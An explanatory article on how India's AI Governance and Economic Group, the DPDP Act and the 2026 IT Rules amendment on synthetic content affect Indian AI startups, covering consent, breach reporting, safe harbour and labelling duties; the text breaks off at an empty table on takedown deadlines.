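# What India's AI Governance and Economic Group Means for Indian AI Startups

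## India's approach to AI rules and the question Mint asked

India has no general law on artificial intelligence. A company that builds or sells AI there is subject to laws written for other purposes, mainly those on computers, personal data and consumer protection, and to the rules of whichever regulator supervises its customers. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy, but finance, health and telecoms have their own ministries and regulators.

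On 13 April 2026, MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), an inter-ministerial body that coordinates the government's AI policy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it. Five days later the ministry announced a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise the group, as IANS reported in *MeitY forms tech policy panel to guide AI governance group* (2026). The AIGEG's tasks include sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" according to how ready India is for them.

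On 26 April the business newspaper Mint published an explainer titled "As India forms AI policy panel, what it means for startups". PracticeMock's *Vishleshan for Regulatory Exams 27th April 2026* (2026), a commentary for civil-service and banking exam candidates, restates Mint's question as whether anything changes for startups today and what they should prepare for. According to PracticeMock, Mint treated the current rules as fragmented and saw this as a coordination problem. MeitY has given the new group the job of coordination.

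PracticeMock illustrates the fragmentation with a healthcare AI startup that has to read the data protection law, the rules for online platforms, the law on clinics and the drug regulator's guidelines, with no single authority to settle conflicts among them. Some in the industry had made the same complaint before the AIGEG existed. In Entrepreneur India's *India’s AI Guidelines Adopt A Softer Approach But With Scope And Limitations*, the commentator Bhat called the differing sector rules "a maze" for an AI provider, since credit-scoring tools and retail chatbots face different audits. Bhat wanted the new group to produce one rulebook for everyone.

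Before April 2026, India had no legal definition of an AI system and no risk classes, but many of its laws applied to AI products, including some binding AI-specific duties that took effect in February 2026. PracticeMock therefore goes too far when it also describes those years as a "regulatory vacuum". The difficulty for a small company is that its legal duties come from many offices and differ widely in legal force.

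### The ladder of legal instruments

Indian authorities issue at least five kinds of document that newspapers may report as "AI rules". They range from an Act of Parliament, which courts enforce, to an office memorandum, which places no duty on companies.

**An Act of Parliament** binds everyone it covers. Courts enforce it, often alongside an authority the Act creates. The Acts that matter most to AI firms are the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) and the Consumer Protection Act, 2019. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how each applies to AI. Section 66D of the IT Act makes it an offence to cheat by impersonating someone through a computer, including with a deepfake. The Central Consumer Protection Authority can penalise a firm for misleading claims about its AI or order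 it to run corrective advertising. The Data Protection Board can investigate AI-driven profiling that misuses personal data. Only Parliament can change an Act, and it tends to be slow. PracticeMock points out that India took five years to get from an expert report on data protection in 2018 to the DPDP Act.

**Rules made under an Act** fill in the detail that Parliament leaves to the government. The responsible ministry writes them and publishes them in the official gazette, and they bind like the Act as long as they stay within the powers it grants. MeitY's main instrument here is the 2021 rules under the IT Act (the IT Rules). They govern intermediaries, which are services that receive, store or transmit information on behalf of others. An amendment in force since 20 February 2026 gave India its first binding duties specific to AI, according to the law firm CMS in *AI laws and regulation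 in India*. The amendment applies only to intermediaries and covers "synthetically generated information", the rules' term for realistic audio or visual content made or altered by computer.

The IT Rules penalise non-compliance indirectly, through the IT Act's safe harbour, which protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post if they meet set duties. An intermediary that ignores the rules may lose that protection, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains, and would then have to answer in court for its users' unlawful content. For a platform with few employees and many users, this liability could be worse than a fixed fine because nobody can predict its size.

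**A regulator's binding directions** come from a body that an Act has given power over one industry or one kind of risk. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) directs banks and other lenders, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) directs brokers and exchanges. A bank that ignores the RBI risks a fine or limits on its business. The RBI usually has no direct power over an AI startup, but a bank that buys the startup's software will write the RBI's demands into the contract. In 2022, CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, issued directions under the IT Act that require organisations in all sectors to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days.

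**An advisory** is written guidance in which a ministry or regulator tells firms how it reads the law or what it would like them to do. It creates no legal duty, so ignoring one is illegal only if an Act or rule already requires the same thing. Advisories can still unsettle a market. In March 2024 MeitY told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. After heavy criticism, the ministry replaced the advisory within the month. The new version dropped the permission requirement but kept the request to label under-tested models. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) covers the episode. The law firm Morrison Foerster treats the 2024 advisory as the operative national guidance until a bill arrives.

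Draft amendments to the IT Rules, which MeitY published on 30 March 2026 and revised on 21 April, would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's advisories, clarifications, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their duties. An intermediary that failed to comply could lose its safe harbour. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) still listed the amendments as a draft in July. The revised text would oblige the ministry to put each advisory in writing and to state its legal basis and the class of intermediaries it covers, which offers some protection against a repeat of the March 2024 advisory. But if the ministry adopts the draft, it will be able to add to platforms' duties by issuing an advisory, without amending the rules each time.

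Indian ministries use an **office memorandum** to write to one another and to set up committees. It instructs officials and places no duties on private companies.

MeitY created the AIGEG by office memorandum, so the group has no statutory powers. As PracticeMock notes, it cannot fine a company or require a licence. Its decisions bind a startup only if a ministry or regulator with its own powers turns them into a rule or direction, or if Parliament passes an Act. The group could draft the single rulebook that Bhat asked for, but other bodies would have to issue it.

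### The AI Governance Guidelines

The AIGEG grew out of the AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding national framework that MeitY published on 5 November 2025. Work on the guidelines began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. MeitY published a subcommittee's draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 comments. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a new committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to write the final text.

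Ravindran and colleagues start from seven principles, which they call sutras and which they adapted from a report that an RBI committee had written for the financial sector:

- public trust as the basis for the rest
- putting people at the centre
- "innovation over restraint"
- fair treatment for everyone
- clear responsibility for what AI systems do
- systems that people can understand
- systems that are safe, resilient and sustainable

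Most of these principles would fit in any country's AI strategy. "Innovation over restraint" is the distinctive one because under it, officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal.

The recommendations cover six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. For startups, the important area is policy and regulation. The committee judged that existing laws can address many AI risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It wanted regulators to govern the uses of AI in their own sectors rather than the underlying technology. It also advised them to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they find them necessary, and to choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves their aim.

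Because India relies on existing law, startups have no new AI statute to comply with, but they must work out which existing laws apply to them. For an AI recruitment tool that discriminates, the committee names four: the laws on disability, transgender persons and wages, and the law against atrocities towards Scheduled Castes and Tribes. The committee recognised this difficulty and proposed a master circular, a single official list of the applicable regulations, as a short-term action. Of the measures in the Guidelines that could help small companies, this would probably cost the government the least, and it needs no new legal power.

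The committee also found gaps in existing laws. For instance, Indian law forbids clinics to reveal the sex of a foetus, and the committee wanted that law reviewed because someone could use an AI model that reads radiology images to reveal it. The committee also asked for amendments to the IT Act because it is unclear how the Act's categories, which date from 2000, apply to software that generates content.

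Companies must obey the law, but the committee's other requests are voluntary. It asks them to set up a channel for complaints, publish reports on the risks of their systems, and adopt industry codes or technical standards. In return, it suggests rewards such as official certification and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a firm may test a product under relaxed rules. It also says a company's liability should depend on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. As the industry matures, the committee says, regulators may make some of the voluntary measures mandatory.

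The committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, with a TPEC to advise it. The existing AI Safety Institute, under the government's IndiaAI Mission, would test systems, draft standards and give technical advice, while sector regulators would remain responsible for enforcement. The body MeitY set up in April 2026 follows this design and also draws on the government's Economic Survey, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. The link to the Survey helps explain the "Economic" in the body's name.

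### What the government told Parliament

Ministers and officials defended this approach in December 2025. On 3 December Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the recently notified DPDP Act covers all AI apps and models, as Lokmat Times reported in *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* (2025). On 16 December MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government would avoid new AI laws unless they were "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

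On 19 December, the minister of state for IT, Jitin Prasada, formally told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, that India did not need a new "horizontal" AI law at that stage, meaning one law across all sectors. According to the official release from the Press Information Bureau (2025), the Guidelines create no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies and rely on the IT Act, the DPDP Act and sector regulations.

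Prasada also told the house that the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, as Lokmat Times reported in *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines being non-binding, since a company with a risky product has to stop only where an Act, a rule or a regulator's direction requires it.

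That position, qualified by the words "at this stage", lasted less than a year. By October 2026, Vaishnaw was saying that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation paper he had promised was still late on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

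### How many startups this concerns

The answer depends on what counts as an AI startup. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau reported that India had around 1.8 lakh (180,000) startups of all kinds, and that nearly 89% of those launched the year before used AI in their products or services. The total presumably comes from the government's register of recognised startups. Under the industry department's 2019 definition, a recognised startup is a firm up to ten years old whose annual turnover has never passed ₹100 crore (one billion rupees) and which is working on a new or improved product or a business that can grow quickly, whether or not it uses AI.

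PracticeMock gives a far smaller figure, over 3,000 active AI startups, without a source or a definition. Both numbers can be roughly right, because a grocery delivery firm with a chatbot belongs in the 89% but not in a count of companies whose main product is AI.

Neither figure shows what the companies make, but the government's support programmes give some indication. By August 2025 the IndiaAI Mission was backing four startups to build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, and a separate initiative had brought 30 applications for particular sectors to the prototype stage. Funders selected these projects, so they don't represent a full count of what startups are building. Together with the 89% figure, they suggest that most Indian startups using AI put it into products for particular markets and do not train large models themselves.

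## Personal data and security incidents: what the law requires

Almost any product with users collects information about them, so the DPDP Act will apply to most Indian AI startups. Its main duties take effect in May 2027. Until then, startups are subject to older, much more limited data rules.

### The timetable

The government notified the rules under the Act in November 2025, though some commentary in April 2026 stated that it had not yet done so. The gazette text of MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) is dated 13 November 2025. The Act and the rules take effect in three stages. The dates for the sections come from the official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023).

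| Start date | Main sections of the Act | Rules | What begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | 2, 18–26, 38–43 | 1, 2, 17–21 | Definitions, the legal existence of the Data Protection Board, the power to make rules |
| 13 November 2026 | 6(9), 27(1)(d) | 4 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | 3–5, the rest of 6, 7–17, the rest of 27, 28–34 | 3, 5–16, 22, 23 | Companies' duties, individuals' rights, exemptions and penalties |

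Lawyers disagree by a day about when the third stage of the DPDP Rules begins. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules* counts from 14 November 2025 and gives 14 May 2027. But *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ministry gave 13 November 2026 as the start of the second stage, which points to 13 May 2027 for the third.

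The government has considered bringing the requirements into force sooner. Four days after MeitY notified the rules, Vaishnaw said it was discussing with industry whether to cut the 18 months to 12, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. In January 2026, The Indian Express (2026) reported that the ministry might apply the 12-month deadline only to the largest technology companies. Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026) reports that the ministry also proposed starting some provisions immediately, including those on transfers abroad and government requests for information. The main deadline appears not to have changed. A 12-month deadline would have expired on 13 November 2026, but two days later Rijo still gave 13 May 2027 as the date for consent notices, breach reports and penalties.

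Vaishnaw correctly told Parliament that the DPDP Act covers AI apps and models, but as of 6 December 2026 it does not yet impose any duties on an ordinary AI startup. The IT Act's 2011 rules on security practices and sensitive personal data remain in force until the last stage of the DPDP Act takes effect, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. CERT-In's incident-reporting directions also continue to apply.

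The stage that began in November 2026 covers consent managers, a new kind of company that lets people give, review and withdraw consent across many services. An AI startup needs to register only if it wants to become one, which requires a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees). Applications go to the Data Protection Board, which had no chairperson or members as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). MeitY had invited candidates in May. If the posts are still empty in May 2027, the duties will still be binding, but nobody will be in place to interpret them or impose a fine.

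### Whose data and whose duty

Section 2(t) of the Act defines personal data as any data about an individual who can be identified from it. For a startup whose app offers spoken English lessons with an AI tutor, this includes voice recordings, transcripts and test scores linked to an account. Removing names takes the data outside the Act only if nobody can work out who the learners are. The Act still applies if the startup moves its servers abroad, because section 3(b) covers foreign processing connected with offering goods or services to people in India.

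Most of the duties fall on the data fiduciary, which section 2(i) defines as whoever decides the purpose and means of processing, alone or with others. The tutoring startup decides what to record and why, so it is the fiduciary. If the startup instead sells the tutor to a chain of schools, and the schools decide what data to collect and what to do with it, the schools are the fiduciary and the startup is a data processor, a firm that handles data on someone else's behalf.

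A fiduciary must have a valid contract with each processor, and under section 8(1) the fiduciary remains responsible for what the processor does, regardless of the contract's terms. So if data leaked at the startup, the Board would normally pursue the schools, which would then try to recover their losses from the startup. For a company that sells only to other businesses, much of the DPDP Act will apply through clauses in its customers' contracts.

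### Notice and consent

Section 4 allows a company to process personal data with the person's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" in section 7. *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026) describes the list of uses as closed. Most of them concern the state, emergencies or employment. One lets any business use data for the particular purpose for which a person volunteered it, as when a pharmacy texts a receipt to a customer who gave her phone number to get one. None covers a company's general interest in improving its product, so the tutoring startup will need consent for most of what it does.

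The request for consent must come with a notice (section 5). Under rule 3, the notice must make sense on its own, without the terms of service. It must itemise the data, state the purpose and describe the service the data makes possible. It must also link to where users can withdraw consent, exercise their rights or complain to the Board. Users must be able to read it in English or in any language listed in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. People who consented before the duty begins must also get a notice "as soon as it is reasonably practicable", though the startup can keep processing their data unless they withdraw consent.

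Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose (section 6(1)). In the Act's example, a telemedicine app asks a patient for access to her phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to provide telemedicine.

The same reasoning applies to AI training. The tutor needs a learner's voice to hold a lesson, but it can do that without keeping the recording to train the next model. A startup that wants to train on recordings should probably list training as a separate purpose and let learners decline it without losing their lessons. It should also keep records, because section 6(10) requires the company to prove in a dispute that it gave notice and obtained consent.

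Section 8(3) requires a company to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if the company is likely to use it to make a decision about someone. This duty would apply to an AI tutor that decides who earns a certificate. The score is also data about the learner, so the duty arguably covers the model's output as well as the records used to produce it.

Learners can also ask for a summary of their data and the names of the companies that received it (section 11). They can have the data corrected or erased (section 12). The startup must publish a contact for questions. It must also answer complaints within a period it chooses, up to 90 days.

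### Security and breach reports

Section 8(5) requires "reasonable security safeguards". Rule 6 gives a minimum list:

- encryption, masking or a similar protection
- control over who can reach the systems
- logs and monitoring that would reveal unauthorised access
- backups
- security clauses in contracts with processors

The company must keep the logs for a year, twice as long as the 180 days in CERT-In's directions.

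A personal data breach includes accidental disclosure and loss of access as well as theft (section 2(u)). The AI tutor repeating one learner's private remarks to another would probably count. The rules set no minimum size, so a leak affecting one person triggers the same reports as a larger one.

From May 2027, a single incident can trigger two reporting procedures. Suppose the startup discovers that an intruder has copied its lesson recordings. It must report the incident to CERT-In within six hours, a requirement already in force. Under rule 7, it must also give the Board and each affected learner an initial account "without delay". Within 72 hours of the discovery, it must send the Board a fuller report on the causes, the remedies, any findings about who was responsible and what it has told the learners. The Board can extend the 72 hours if the company asks in writing. For a team of five,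 the six-hour deadline is likely to be harder to meet, because the engineers will still be trying to fix the vulnerability.

Mondaq's *Data Privacy, AI and Technology Newsletter* (2026) recommends defences against attackers who use AI, including training staff to recognise AI-generated scams, verifying voice calls and video messages that involve money or sensitive information, and requiring multi-factor authentication on internet-facing systems. Such advice creates no duty by itself. But the Board will have to decide what "reasonable" safeguards are, and a company that ignored widely published recommendations would have a weaker defence after a breach.

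### Deletion, children and transfers abroad

A company must erase personal data when the person withdraws consent or when the purpose has ended, whichever comes first, unless another law requires it to keep the data (section 8(7)). But Rule 8(3) requires every fiduciary to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year after the processing, for purposes that mostly concern the state's access to information. MeitY gives the example of an e-book shop that must keep a customer's order details for a year even if she deletes her account. The tutoring startup would have to do the same with a departed learner's data, but it could not use the data for training during that time because she has withdrawn her consent.

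Rule 8 also requires some platforms to delete the data of users who have been inactive for three years. It covers only online shops and social media services with at least two crore (20 million) registered users in India, and gaming services with at least 50 lakh (5 million), so it affects few startups.

The rules on children's data could cause the tutoring startup more trouble than anything else in the Act, which defines a child as anyone under 18. Before processing a child's data, the company must obtain a parent's verifiable consent and check that the parent is an identifiable adult (section 9(1) and rule 10). It can do this check using details it already holds, or an identity record or token from an authorised body. Section 9(3) also bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and targeting advertising at them.

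An AI tutor that records a child's mistakes and adapts its lessons may well be monitoring her behaviour. The rules exempt educational institutions that monitor children for their educational activities, and define such an institution as one "of learning that imparts education". It is unclear whether a private app qualifies. If it doesn't, the product's central feature would be unlawful for learners under 18, unless the government lowers the age under section 9(5) for a company whose processing is "verifiably safe". A 2026 order under the Act clarifies the consent requirements for children, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

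A startup may send personal data to a foreign cloud or model provider unless the government has restricted transfers to that country (section 16). Rule 15 lets the government add conditions on giving the data to a foreign state or its agencies. Stricter sector rules still apply, which matters to startups that sell to banks.

When an Indian startup processes data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client, section 17(1)(d) exempts it from most of the duties, including notice, consent and breach reporting. The startup must still protect the data and is responsible for how its processors handle it.

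### Penalties

| Breach | Section | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate security safeguards | 8(5) | ₹250 crore |
| Failure to report a breach to the Board or to affected people | 8(6) | ₹200 crore |
| Breach of the duties on children's data | 9 | ₹200 crore |
| Breach of the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries | 10 | ₹150 crore |
| Most other breaches, including those of notice, consent and erasure | various | ₹50 crore |

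A fine near the largest the law allows, ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), would close almost any young company, but it is unlikely. The Board can fine only for a "significant" breach, and section 33 requires it to consider whether the penalty is proportionate and how it would affect the company. The Board can also accept a voluntary undertaking to fix a problem, which ends the proceedings if the company honours it. If a company has been penalised two or more times, the government can block public access to its service on the Board's advice (section 37).

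Significant data fiduciaries are companies that the government designates because of the volume or sensitivity of their data, or the risks they pose to individuals or the state. They must appoint a data protection officer in India and an independent auditor, and carry out an impact assessment and an audit every 12 months. Rule 13 also requires them to check that their "algorithmic software" is unlikely to endanger people's rights, which is about as close as the DPDP regime comes to regulating AI systems directly. The law sets no minimum size, so the government could in principle designate a small firm that holds very sensitive data.

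### Training on personal data

The Act does not mention AI models, so developers have to apply its general terms to training.

Much training data comes from the public web, and section 3(c)(ii) leaves some of it outside the Act. The exclusion covers personal data that a person has made public herself, such as details in her own blog, and data that someone else had a legal duty to publish. The Act still applies if a friend posts her phone number or a hacker leaks it. Developers who collect millions of pages usually can't tell who put a detail online or whether they had a legal duty to do so. It is also uncertain what happens if she deletes her blog after a developer has copied it.

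Asking millions of strangers for consent to use data covered by the Act is impractical. The remaining option is the research exemption in section 17(2)(b), under which the Act does not apply to processing "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes". To qualify, the company must not use the data to make a decision about a particular person, and it must meet the standards in the rules' Second Schedule. These include using only the data it needs, keeping it only as long as necessary and securing it.

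A developer can reasonably argue that training qualifies for the research exemption. The Act doesn't define research or confine it to universities, and training extracts patterns from many people's data without deciding anything about any of them. But building a commercial product is not obviously research, and if every company could use the exemption for training, the consent rules would have little effect on AI. The exemption also wouldn't apply when the tutor uses a learner's past recordings to choose her next lesson. Until the Board or a court settles the question, a startup whose business depends on the broad reading is taking a real risk.

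Deleting data after training is harder still. If a learner withdraws consent, training done before then remains lawful under section 6(5). The company must stop using her recordings and delete them after the compulsory one-year retention period. But the trained model remains, and the law does not settle whether it contains her personal data.

Section 2(h) defines data broadly enough to include any representation of information that a machine can process. That arguably covers a model's parameters, though some hold that parameters are not a record of anybody. If users can get the model to reproduce a person's address, the company is in practice still storing and disclosing it. Retraining a model without one person's data can cost far more than deleting a file. A cautious startup would record which datasets went into each version, leave withdrawn data out of the next version, and test whether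 the current version repeats personal details.

### When three firms share a product

Few startups train their own large models, so responsibility for data often involves several companies. For example, an American developer might build a speech model, a Bengaluru firm might fine-tune it on Indian accents, and the tutoring startup might put the result in its app. The AI Governance Guidelines suggest that liability should depend on a company's function. The DPDP Act has no separate roles for developers, fine-tuners and deployers, so responsibility for each set of data depends on who decided the purpose and means of processing it.

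The American developer chose its own training data and would be the fiduciary for any of it that falls under the Act. The Bengaluru firm is a fiduciary for recordings it collects for its own purposes. If it handles only the tutoring startup's recordings, and only on the startup's instructions, it is a processor. The tutoring startup is the fiduciary for what learners say in the app, even if the speech goes straight to a server in the United States.

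A single contract term can change a company's role. If the American developer keeps the learners' speech to improve its own model, it becomes a fiduciary for that use because it is pursuing its own purpose. The startup would then be disclosing data to another fiduciary and would need to cover this in its notice. A learner who asked would be entitled to the developer's name. Where two companies decide together why and how to process the data, both can be fiduciaries, and the Act gives no formula for dividing a penalty between them.

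The tutoring startup answers to the Board for its processors' failures, but it may have little power to inspect a large foreign supplier or negotiate its standard terms. Before signing, it should at least find out whether the supplier trains on customers' data, how fast it reports breaches and whether it deletes data on request. The 72 hours for completing the report to the Board start when the fiduciary becomes "aware" of a breach, but the rules don't explain whether a processor's knowledge counts. If it does, a supplier that takes two days to report a breach leaves the startup one day to complete its report.

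### The exemption for startups

Under section 17(3), the government can exempt classes of data fiduciaries, including startups, from some duties after considering the volume and nature of the data they process. The exemption can cover notice (section 5), accuracy (8(3)), erasure once the purpose ends or consent is withdrawn (8(7)), the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries (10) and requests for access (11). A startup here means a private limited company, partnership or limited liability partnership that is incorporated in India and officially recognised as a startup.

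The exemption would help less than that list suggests. An exempt startup would still need informed consent under section 6, which is hard to get without giving people something like a notice. It would still have to erase data when a user asks, because section 12 is not on the list. It would also keep its duties on security, breach reports and children's data, which carry the three largest fines.

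No startup benefits from the exemption yet, because section 17 does not take effect until May 2027. The Indian Express reported in January 2026 that the government was considering separate compliance regimes for large companies and startups, but founders can't rely on relief until the government publishes a notification in the gazette.

Section 17(5) gives the government a much wider power, for five years, to exempt any class of fiduciary from any provision of the Act. The government could use either power by notification, without going back to Parliament. The AIGEG cannot issue the notification, but its chair runs the ministry responsible for the Act, so a recommendation from the group could lead fairly quickly to relief for startups from some data duties. However, Anandan reports that the Supreme Court is considering a constitutional challenge to the Act's exemption powers, so a startup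 that built its compliance plans around an exemption could lose it.

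## AI-generated content: labels, takedowns and liability

A startup can also face legal trouble over its product's output, for example if its chatbot defames someone or a customer uses its video tool to fake a politician's speech. Whether the company is liable depends largely on the safe harbour in section 79 of the IT Act. The February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules made that protection conditional on meeting new duties for AI-generated audio, images and video.

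### How safe harbour works

Section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act defines an intermediary, for a particular electronic record, as anyone who receives, stores or transmits that record for someone else or provides a service with respect to it. The definition names internet providers, web hosts, search engines and online marketplaces, among others. Because the test applies to each record separately, a company can be an intermediary for some of its content and not for the rest. For example, a marketplace is an intermediary for a seller's product photos but not for slogans written by its own marketing team. In September 2026 the government questioned Meta's status as an intermediary over advertisements, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026).

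Section 79(1), reproduced in UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*, limits the protection to "third party information" that the intermediary hosts or makes available. To keep the protection, the company must meet four conditions:

- It plays a limited role. Either it only gives access to a system that carries other people's information, or it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains.
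- It observes due diligence, which means following the IT Rules.
- It has not conspired in the unlawful act or helped anyone commit it.
- It promptly removes unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this means a court order or a government notice.

A company that fails in due diligence loses the section 79 exemption, according to *The Information Technology Act 2000*, a guide from the government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD). Losing the exemption does not by itself make the company liable. A prosecutor or claimant still has to show that the content broke some other law and that the company is responsible under it, but the company can no longer use section 79 to end the case. Under section 85, if a company commits an offence under the Act, the people in charge of it, who may include founders,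 are also guilty unless they prove that they did not know of the offence or took due care to prevent it.

### Whether an AI service is an intermediary

In July 2026 the government was asked in the Lok Sabha whether generative AI services, including chatbots, are intermediaries. It was also asked whether it planned separate guidelines to distinguish AI systems that help people reach third-party content from those that generate their own. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, said in a written reply on 29 July that whether a service is an intermediary depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. In ANI's account, he promised continued consultation but no separate guidelines.

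The reply adds little to the text of the Act, and it leaves each company to classify its own functions. For example, a startup's app might help shopkeepers make video adverts. The app stores the photos they upload, shows finished adverts in a public gallery, and uses a model to write the scripts and generate a lifelike presenter to read them. The startup is an intermediary for the uploaded photos, but its position on the scripts is much less certain.

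The startup could argue that the shopkeeper asked for the script and that it merely delivered the result. The IT Rules partly support this, since they place duties on intermediaries that offer tools for creating content, which implies that a toolmaker can be an intermediary. But section 79 protects intermediaries only for third-party information, and nobody outside the company wrote the script. A model that writes text also seems to "select or modify" the information it sends.

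How much the user contributed will probably matter. If the shopkeeper types in a false accusation against a rival and the model reads it aloud, the accusation is clearly his. If he asks only for a cheerful advert and the model generates the accusation itself, it is hard to name any third party as the source. Chatbots that answer factual questions usually fall into the second case. No Indian court appears to have settled this, so a firm whose model generates the content should assume it has no safe harbour. It would then be liable for the model's output under the ordinary law on defamation, copyright and consumer protection, much as a publisher is.

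Such a firm would take a risk if it left its content unlabelled on the ground that the labelling duties apply only to intermediaries. MeitY seems ready to apply the rules to generative AI. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI generated content and combating deepfakes* mentions a recent ministry notice about Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that referred to intermediaries' duties to report crimes. X is also a social platform, so the notice does not settle the status of a standalone chatbot. A startup that told the ministry it was not an intermediary would also struggle to claim safe harbour in court, since that protection is only for intermediaries.

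### What the February 2026 amendment covers

MeitY notified the amendment on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force ten days later. SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026) sets out the definition of synthetically generated information, which is audio, visual or audio-visual material that someone has created or altered using a computer. The material must appear real and depict a person or event in a way that makes people likely to take it for a real one.

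The definition doesn't cover text, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*, so a chatbot that produces only text has nothing to label under these rules. Cartoons are also outside the definition, because nobody would mistake them for real people. The lifelike presenter in the advert app probably falls within it even if she isn't based on a real person, because viewers would think she was real.

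The rules exclude three kinds of work:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, that does not materially change the meaning
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and educational or research materials, as long as the result is not a false document
- use of a computer solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original

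India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026) reports that the ministry has confirmed in its published FAQs that AI-assisted educational content needs no label if it misrepresents nothing. That should help the English-tutoring startup from the previous section, whose tutor speaks in a realistic synthetic voice. Dubbing companies are less certain to be exempt. Adding Tamil subtitles to a Hindi interview fits the exclusion for translation, but cloning the speaker's voice so that she appears to speak Tamil replaces the original audio, which is arguably a material part of the interview.

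Satire is another uncertain area. Nishith Desai Associates expect obvious parody to fall outside the definition, but point out that people will disagree about whether a re-enactment or an embellished clip is indistinguishable from reality.

### What toolmakers must do

An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing unlawful material. The rules single out four kinds:

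- sexual abuse material involving children, intimate images shared without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading content
- false documents and false electronic records
- material on making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- deceptive depictions of a real person's identity, voice, conduct or statements, or of a real-world event

The rules do not specify which measures are reasonable. A startup would probably need to block some requests and scan its model's output. If it builds on another company's model, it can use that company's filters, but it should test them, because the duty falls on whoever offers the tool to users.

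All other synthetic content must carry a label. On images and video the label must be prominent, and audio must begin with a spoken disclosure. Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent metadata or a similar marker, including a unique identifier, that traces the file to the system used to make it. The company must not let users remove or hide the label or the marker. The advert app therefore cannot lawfully offer an option to export videos without the label, though many shopkeepers would presumably pay for it.

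These companies must also warn users that misuse can lead to prosecution, removal of content, loss of their account and, where the law requires it, disclosure of their identity to the victim. When the companies learn of a violation, they must act quickly. The original notification cited only the code of criminal procedure in two places where it should also have cited the penal code. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) fixed the error on 26 February, six days after the rules took effect.

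### Extra duties for large platforms

A social media service with more than 5 million registered users in India is a "significant social media intermediary". Before publishing a post, it must ask the user whether the content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label any synthetic content. A shopkeeper who uploads an advert to such a platform will therefore have to declare whether it is synthetic, even though he is not an intermediary.

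A large platform fails in its due diligence if it "knowingly permitted" unlawful or unlabelled synthetic content. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* describes this test as also covering a failure to act. Nishith Desai Associates object that the rules do not define knowledge or explain whether a platform could lose safe harbour because its detector missed a fake. They expect cautious platforms to label so much content that users stop noticing the labels. Platforms could then mark lightly edited photographs from a startup's customers as AI-generated.

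Officials promised platforms time to integrate labelling technology before strict enforcement, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech*. Companies will have to be ready to show that their systems work. The promise offers limited protection in court, because the rules have been in force since 20 February and a judge hearing a victim's claim could apply them from that date.

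### Takedown limits

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for handling unlawful content and complaints. Nishith Desai Associates compare the old and new limits:

| Duty | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
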